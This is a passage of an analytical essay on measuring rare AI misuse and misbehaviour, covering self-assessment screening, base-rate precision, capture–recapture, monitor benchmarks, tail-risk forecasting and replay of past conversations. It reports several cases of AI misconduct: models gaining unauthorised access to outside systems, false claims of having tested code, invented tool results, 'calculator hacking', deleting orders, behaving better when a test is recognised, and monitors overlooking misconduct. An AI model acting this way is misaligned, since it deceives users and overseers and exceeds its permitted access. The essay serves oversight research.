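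Fact-checking is easiest when a reliable reference exists. A program could look up every court case that a model cites and report how many don't exist, without showing anyone the conversations. It would have caught all six invented cases in the New York brief. But each kind of claim would need a different reference, and some claims have none, such as whether a colleague's silence at lunch was hostile.

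A provider could run a sample of the code a model wrote to look for failures that a judge missed. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 conversations in which a model wrote code, and labels 200 as failures and 9,800 as successes. The provider then runs the code from 500 randomly chosen successes, and 40 of them (8%) fail. If that rate applies to all 9,800, the judge missed about 780 failures, with a 95% range of roughly 580 to 1,050. Even if all 200 reported failures were real, the judge would have caught only about 20% of all failures.

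So a check of 500 conversations could show that the judge was missing most failures, even if all those users were satisfied. The check would work best for short programs that run on their own, since much real code needs the user's files or database. The tests would also have to include the right cases. For example, the membership function would fail only if a tester tried 29 February.

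## How much does checking every conversation separately recover?

Screening judges each conversation separately instead of grouping conversations first, so it can flag a case even if there are no others like it. Suppose a million conversations contain ten attempts to get help with a poison, each disguised as a different subject. Clustering would scatter them among ordinary conversations, but a screening model could still flag any one of them.

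Screening can also cover all the traffic a provider can read, rather than just a sample. If 100 million conversations contain 100 cases, a 1% sample would include about one of them. A classifier with only 50% recall would flag about 50 of the cases if it checked every conversation.

Anthropic screened conversations long before it built its newest tools. *Building safeguards for Claude*, its page on enforcement systems, describes classifiers that each check for specific types of harm during a conversation. Most of these are Claude models with special prompts or extra training. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse images. Such checks work best for harms that somebody has already thought of.

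### Anthropic's self-assessment

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used a broader check called self-assessment, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation.

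The check takes little extra computing because Claude has just processed the conversation and its intermediate calculations are still in memory. A separate model would have to read the whole conversation. *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, cites Anthropic's figures of ten extra tokens per check and less than 2% more computing. Anthropic's earlier safeguards added about 24%. Ten tokens are too few for a full explanation, so the figure probably describes harmless conversations, which need only a brief answer.

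Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment runs on a large portion of Claude's traffic and is available on every model released since Fable 5. Users don't see the assessments. Self-assessment doesn't block anything, so if Anthropic's real-time safeguards miss a dangerous request and Claude answers it, it can only alert reviewers afterwards.

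On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

Prothom Alo writes, for example, that in August alone the system detected more than 100,000 cases connected with child sexual abuse and linked to a single customer, and that Anthropic reported them to the authorities.

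This discovery is weak evidence of how well self-assessment finds isolated cases. A detector with a recall of only 1% would still flag about 1,000 of 100,000 cases, enough to start an investigation, but it would have a 99% chance of missing one person who asked a single dangerous question.

Harms that Claude wasn't trained to flag are a better test of self-assessment's range. Prothom Alo reports that researchers removed examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data for self-assessment, and Claude still detected 90% of these threats. This is encouraging because a new kind of misuse won't be in the training data either. But Claude presumably knew a lot about fraud and hacking from its general training, so it may do worse with a harm that nobody has described before.

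### Why most flags are false when cases are rare

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, and a detector has a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A million conversations contain ten cases, and the detector flags about nine of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

In general, if p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

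precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p)).

The table applies this to a million conversations, with the same detector throughout.

| Prevalence | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 940 | 9,990 | 8.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.4 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.94 | 10,000 | 0.009% |

The number of false flags hardly changes across the table because almost all conversations are harmless at every prevalence. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about a million flags. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each, the provider would need more than 10,000 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading harmless private conversations.

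Raising recall wouldn't solve this. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, raising it from 94% to 100% would add less than one true flag per million conversations, while lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false ones. For half of the flags to be correct at 94% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 106,000.

These figures probably understate how well self-assessment works, because they combine its 94% result for high-priority conversations with a false-positive rate that may apply to all its flags. If most false flags are low-priority, reviewers can check them last.

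### Reducing the number of flags

Suppose 90% of the true flags in our example get a high priority, but only 2% of the false ones do. A second, more expensive model then reads the high-priority conversations and confirms 90% of the true cases and 5% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented, but they show how quickly the number of flagged conversations can fall.

| What remains | True cases | Harmless conversations | Precision |
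|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged conversations | 9.4 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| High-priority flags | 8.5 | 200 | 4% |
| Flags confirmed by the second model | 7.6 | 10 | 43% |

Reviewers now have about 18 conversations to read instead of 10,000. The second model can be expensive because it checks only the conversations the first one flags. Checking all of them at 100 times the first model's cost per conversation would only about double the total cost of screening.

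But each stage also loses true cases, and overall recall has fallen from 94% to 76%. The second model may do worse than the example assumes, because the harmless conversations it reads are the ones the first model wrongly flagged. A security researcher testing their own company's network may look like an attacker to both models. If the second model confirmed half of the harmless conversations instead of 5%, 100 would remain flagged and precision would be 7%.

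Anthropic ran a much larger search of its own tests in two stages. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

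Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. The fourth was in another set of transcripts where Claude had access, which the search had missed. Anthropic found this set in August while preparing material for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. A random sample of one million of the 481 million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of containing any of the four.

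The first stage could be simple because an agent that breaks into an outside system over the internet should usually leave an address in its transcript. Many kinds of misuse have no such common sign. A request for help with a weapon might contain no suspicious words, so a simple first stage would discard it before a better model could read it.

Finding all four known incidents again is also weaker evidence than it seems. A search with 47% recall would still find all four about 5% of the time. The incidents also resembled each other, since all four took place in tests built by the same outside company, and Anthropic already knew about them when it widened the search.

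Clustering can reduce the reviewers' work further. If 10,000 flagged conversations form 100 clusters, an analyst can read five from each, or 500 in total. One cluster might contain students asking about the history of chemical weapons, and another novelists planning a murder scene. The one-sentence explanations from self-assessment would be useful for clustering because they describe what seemed wrong as well as the subject.

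But a true case can still be hidden in a harmless-looking cluster, as it can in a general run. An analyst who dismisses the novelists' cluster may also dismiss someone who was pretending to be a novelist. Clusters are therefore safer for deciding what to read first than for deciding what to ignore.

### What the 78% measures

To measure recall directly, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful conversations self-assessment missed, which is hard to learn by reading a random sample. In our example, the detector leaves about 990,000 conversations unflagged, and these contain 0.6 true cases on average. Reviewers would therefore have to read an average of about 1.65 million unflagged conversations to find one missed case.

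Zhang and colleagues instead compared self-assessment with a stronger classifier. Self-assessment agreed with that classifier's flags 78% of the time, but its recall could be higher or lower.

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier correctly flags 700 of them. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 546. The comparison doesn't cover the other 300, so self-assessment's recall could be anywhere from 55%, if it missed them all, to 85%, if it caught them all.

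The stronger classifier may also flag harmless conversations. Suppose it flags 1,000 conversations, of which 800 are harmful and 200 are harmless. If self-assessment flagged 780 of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones, it would find 97.5% of the harmful conversations, but its agreement rate with the stronger classifier would be 78%.

The 1% false-positive rate has a similar weakness if it also relies on the stronger classifier. Any harmful conversation that self-assessment flagged but the stronger classifier missed would then count as a false positive.

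### Using two detectors to estimate missed cases

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. If half the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half the fish. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate how many harmful conversations two detectors have both missed.

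Let A be the number of confirmed cases found by the first detector, B the number found by the second, and M the number found by both. If the detectors make mistakes independently, the first should find the same share of the second detector's cases as it finds of all cases. Its recall is then about M/B, and the estimated total number of cases is

N = A × B ÷ M.

For example, suppose the first detector finds 600 cases, the second finds 500, and 300 of these cases are found by both. The estimate is 600 × 500 ÷ 300 = 1,000 cases. Together the detectors have found 800, so about 200 are missing. Reviewers have to remove false flags first, because a false flag from only one detector increases A or B without increasing M, which makes the estimate too high.

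The estimate can be far off if both detectors miss the same cases. Suppose that of 1,000 harmful conversations, 600 are openly harmful and 400 are disguised. The detectors' mistakes are independent within each kind, but both miss a much larger share of the disguised conversations.

| | Openly harmful | Disguised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| First detector finds | 540 | 40 | 580 |
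| Second detector finds | 480 | 40 | 520 |
| Both find | 432 | 4 | 436 |

The formula gives 580 × 520 ÷ 436, or about 692 cases. The detectors have found 664 different cases between them, so the provider would think only 28 were missing. The true number is 336, twelve times as many. The provider would also estimate the first detector's recall as 436 ÷ 520, or 84%, when it is really 58%.

The 78% result for self-assessment is the same kind of ratio as M/B, so shared errors would make it overstate recall. There is good reason to expect such errors, because two models from the same family may well be misled by the same cover story. Anthropic says its classifiers are generally Claude models, so the stronger classifier is probably one too.

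Another problem with self-assessment is that the model judges a conversation it took part in. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a prompt that persuades Claude to help an attacker may also persuade it that nothing was wrong, but offers no experiment showing how often this happens. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss people who deliberately try to get around its safeguards. An attacker could also try to fool a separate model that reads the same conversation, but would need wording that works on both models.

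A provider can better estimate how many cases are missing by comparing detectors that rely on different evidence. One could read conversations while the other uses payment records, reports from victims or tips from outside investigators. A cover story that fools a language model wouldn't affect a payment record. But if one detector mostly finds open misuse and the other mostly finds disguised misuse, they will have few cases in common, and the formula will overestimate how many are missing.

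### How clustering can find a classifier's mistakes

A cluster of conversations can show that a classifier keeps failing on the same kind of conversation, even though a single unflagged conversation doesn't show whether the classifier was right not to flag it.

Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's concern rating for each cluster of conversations with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged conversations in that cluster. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. But in some worrying clusters, the classifiers flagged only 31% or 60% of conversations. The comparison can also reveal false positives, where the classifiers often flag conversations in a harmless cluster.

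If every conversation in a cluster is harmful and a classifier flags 31% of them, its recall for that kind of misuse is 31%. This may be enough to catch someone who does it repeatedly. If a person has ten such conversations and the classifier's errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one. If the person used the same successful disguise each time, the errors wouldn't be independent, and the classifier might miss all ten.

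The comparison won't reveal that a classifier missed one unusual case, because a cluster must be large enough to attract attention. Clio's concern scores also come from Claude, so if Claude and the classifiers both rate a harmful conversation as harmless, there is no disagreement to investigate.

### Screening for misbehaviour by the model

The self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues describe is meant to detect harmful requests from users. In the earlier example, the owner of a subscription business asked for ordinary code, and the assistant falsely claimed to have tested it. Claude could accurately report that the request was harmless without revealing the lie. To find it, a provider would have to screen the model's conduct too.

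*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 22 language models detect misbehaviour. It pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same task. The examples include insecure code, answers that a misleading hint changed from right to wrong, and "specification gaming", where a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task properly.

The miss rate is the share of misbehaviour that a monitor fails to flag (1 minus recall), and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. The models varied widely, but most of those with fewer misses had more false alarms. The open-source models missed considerably more misbehaviour than the proprietary ones.

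We should expect such a trade-off if monitors differ mainly in how readily they flag responses. A monitor that flags every doubtful response will catch more misbehaviour but also wrongly flag more harmless responses. Making a monitor flag more or less readily only reduces one of these errors by increasing the other, whereas a better monitor could reduce both.

The benchmark also makes precision look much better than it would be in real traffic, because half of its examples are misbehaviour. If a monitor had a 10% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, 90% of its flags on the benchmark would be correct. For a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, only about 1 in 11,000 of its flags would be correct.

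Yang and colleagues also chose examples that people could verify. For specification gaming, they kept an example only if two experts agreed that the model had exploited a loophole, and they excluded tasks where they couldn't build a clear pair. This makes the answers more reliable, but it leaves out the ambiguous cases that a monitor would probably find hardest.

They then trained a small open model on 153,581 further examples to test whether it would learn to recognise misbehaviour in general. It improved mostly on misbehaviour similar to its training examples, and not reliably on new kinds. This is less encouraging than Anthropic's result, in which self-assessment achieved 90% on fraud and cyberattacks. Both results can hold because Fable 5 is far more capable than the small model, and a request for help with fraud is often easier to recognise than a hidden shortcut in a model's own work.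 But Anthropic's result doesn't show that screening will detect unfamiliar misbehaviour by a model.

Anthropic also monitors how its own staff and systems use Claude. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers tests of automated "offline" monitoring, which checks activity after it has happened. These tests matter because an agent inside an AI company may have access to the company's code and research. They can measure how well a monitor recognises the examples its designers gave it, but they don't cover activity the monitor never receives. According to a blog post on ai.rud.is (2026), the offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees, or all use of some sensitive computing systems.

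Incomplete coverage reduces recall. If a monitor catches 94% of the misbehaviour in the activity it checks, but checks only 80% of all activity, it catches about 75% of all misbehaviour, assuming that misbehaviour is equally common in the unchecked 20%.

Anthropic told investors about both problems when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company acknowledged that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment and may miss misbehaviour that is subtle or spread over many actions. It also acknowledged that AI systems have themselves misbehaved when assessing other models. A monitor that deliberately overlooked misconduct would fail to flag it, just as a mistaken one would, and comparing the monitor with another copy of the same model might not show which had happened.

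## What can testing reveal about behaviour too rare to appear in sampled traffic?

Even perfect screening catches a harmful answer only after the model has given it. Developers can sometimes find the danger before any user does by testing the model directly. They can measure how close the model comes to a bad answer and extrapolate to much heavier use. They can also rerun past conversations with a new model before its release, or have another model search for prompts that make the tested model misbehave.

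### Forecasting from near misses

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely word at every step. When it answered each question 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

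Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to forecast failures. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest p, so they forecast how high p will rise as the number of prompts grows. They first convert p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

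Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events like record floods, suggests that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is therefore

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a,

and the matching elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

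Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. Ten of them (1%) have an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one (0.1%) has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5, which gives the forecasts in the table.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability that one prompt should exceed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
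| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, all the answers would almost certainly have been harmless. But if users send 100,000 such prompts, the fitted line implies about a 10% chance of at least one harmful answer. Most of that risk comes from prompts that each have less than a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer.

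The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. If the second measurement had been about a third as high, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 0.3% instead of 1.7%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but ten is still a small number.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000.

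The average error was much larger, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the earlier 72% figure, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts tended to err on the side of caution. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

In most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate without generating any answers. A model can word the same dangerous information in many other ways, so p understates the risk. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled whole answers and looked for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce the term in more than half of its answers.

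Angell and colleagues developed a way to estimate how likely a model is to give any kind of harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and correct for the difference between the two versions. If the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. The estimates match those from ordinary sampling but require 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on models like Claude or GPT-5.

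### When the test prompts differ from real ones

Forecasts depend on the tail keeping its shape beyond the tested range. Extreme-value theory allows two other shapes, and Jones and colleagues chose theirs partly by analogy with how language models improve during training. Their largest tests used hundreds of thousands of prompts, far fewer than the billions a popular service receives.

The test prompts must also resemble those users will send, because small differences in wording can greatly change how a model responds. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one question, rewording raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

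They then randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to a test set and used it to forecast the risk in the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the task was easy. Each question had 25 rewordings, so almost every question in the larger set also appeared in the test set with different wording, and the larger set was only 2.3 times the size. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source. Neither study shows that a forecast would hold if users began to ask for different things.

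In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare behaviour occurs without access to a model's weights, using artificial prompts that a program assembles from random numbers. They work towards rare behaviour in steps. For example, if 10% of prompts produce answers above a certain length, they generate more prompts like those and find the length that 10% of the new answers exceed. Four such steps reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Their estimates varied substantially when they changed how the program assembled prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in actual use.

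### Replaying past conversations

A developer can get more realistic test prompts from its own traffic. In December 2025, OpenAI described tests built from users' conversations, and it later published a fuller study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take a random user message from a conversation with an older model, keep the conversation up to and including that message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. An automated audit also looks for kinds that nobody has defined yet.

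The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The team fixed its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before any member had looked at the results. The table compares some of these forecasts with the observed rates, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
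| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. For harmful content whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, predicted it correctly in seven of the 13.

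But for GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than a forecast of no change. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be.

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later replayed conversations from before that model's release and found their audit would have detected the behaviour before the release. This is encouraging because nobody had defined the behaviour in advance, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

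For GPT-5.4, replay predicted that calculator hacking would become rarer, but it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that a perfect copy of the live service would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. Developers can probably eliminate much of this error, but until they do, a reassuring forecast could be badly wrong.

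Replay has the same sampling limit as aggregate analysis. OpenAI says replay can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Behaviours that nobody defined in advance have to be more common for an audit to find them, because it may need several cases to recognise one. Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 actual conversations with GPT-5.4. They calculate that this rules out only new behaviours that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations, assuming the audit finds every behaviour with at least ten cases. The rule of three would give a limit of about 1 in 230,000, but only if the audit could recognise a new behaviour from a single case.

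### Does a model behave the same way in a test?

A test is misleading if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Replay reduces the problem because the prompts come from real people. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, the model labelled nearly all the conventional ones as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

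Replaying an agent's work realistically is harder. A developer can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of similar tool calls, a third model could no longer tell the simulated sessions from the real ones.

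Replaying a session with a model imitating the agent's tools can reveal the agent's decisions, but not their actual effects. Suppose OpenAI replayed the earlier session in which an agent deleted 40,000 orders, and the new agent tried a different deletion command. The imitating model would have to invent the database's reply, so OpenAI would learn that the agent was willing to delete the orders, but not whether the command would have worked.

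Replay also tests only one reply at a time. A user might respond differently to the new model, and the conversation might gradually become harmful over the next ten turns. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but their experiments were preliminary. A new model may also attract new kinds of requests, which past conversations can't contain.

### Searching for a named behaviour

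Developers can also look for rare failures directly. An automated auditor is a model that starts from an instruction such as "see whether the model deceives its user", writes prompts, and uses the replies to choose what to try next. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods, used an auditor called Petri to turn 106 starting instructions into full conversations with each model. The researchers kept the 50 conversations that scored highest for being concerning or bizarre.

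Such a search can find a failure that a billion ordinary conversations might not contain. But the researchers choose instructions likely to cause trouble and then keep the worst results, so the share of bad conversations does not estimate how often users would see such failures.

For a given kind of prompt, the failure rate in actual use is the share of conversations that contain such a prompt multiplied by the chance that the model fails on it. An auditor can measure only the chance of failure. Suppose the model fails on 20% of the auditor's prompts. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a similar prompt, 100 million conversations will include about 20,000 failures, but if only 1 in 10 million does, they will include about two.

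Angell and colleagues also deliberately make harmful answers more common, but they can still estimate a probability because they know how likely each answer is under both versions of the model. Auditors who invent prompts can't make the same estimate, because nobody knows how likely a real user is to write a particular one. Some tools, such as Bloom, report how often a behaviour occurs across model-generated scenarios, but that rate applies only to those scenarios.

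A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the auditor's prompts aren't a random sample. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can miss a behaviour by looking in the wrong place, or find one that is too rare to matter. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri different resources, such as a codebase, to test coding agents for three defined behaviours, including sycophancy. It reports that the results can depend on which resources the auditor receives.

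Invented scenarios are also easier for a model to recognise as tests. In two groups of conventional alignment tests, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may not do so in other situations.

Despite these problems, one confirmed example of a model helping with a weapon is reason enough to fix the model, however rare the behaviour is. For less severe behaviour, a developer can use the example to define the behaviour precisely and then measure its frequency by replay. This would work for false claims of having tested code, which may well be common enough to appear in a large replay.

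### Which gaps does testing fill?

The table compares the three methods on the main gaps in aggregate analysis.

| Gap | Forecasting | Replay | Directed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare behaviour | Can estimate a rate if the tail keeps its shape | Limited by the number of replayed conversations | Can find an example but not a rate |
| Agents' effects on outside systems | Not tested | Shows attempted actions, with simulated results | Shows actions in a test environment |
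| Traffic the provider can't read | Can use invented prompts, which may be unrealistic | Usually leaves it out | Can imitate it, without knowing how common each use is |
| Misbehaviour that users don't notice | Only if the judge recognises it | Only if the judge recognises it | Only if the judge recognises it |
| Misuse spread over many accounts | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Testing helps most when privacy restrictions keep a developer from reading conversations, since it can invent the requests a bank might make without seeing the bank's real ones. OpenAI's main replay study left out business and API customers, temporary chats, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. But outsiders can use replay with public conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the study with 100,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset, and the average error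 rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

These methods all test how the model responds, not what users do, so none of them can find people who divide a harmful project among many accounts. A developer could test whether the model answers each of the 80 ordinary requests in the earlier example, but it probably would, and answering is appropriate for almost everyone who sends such a request.
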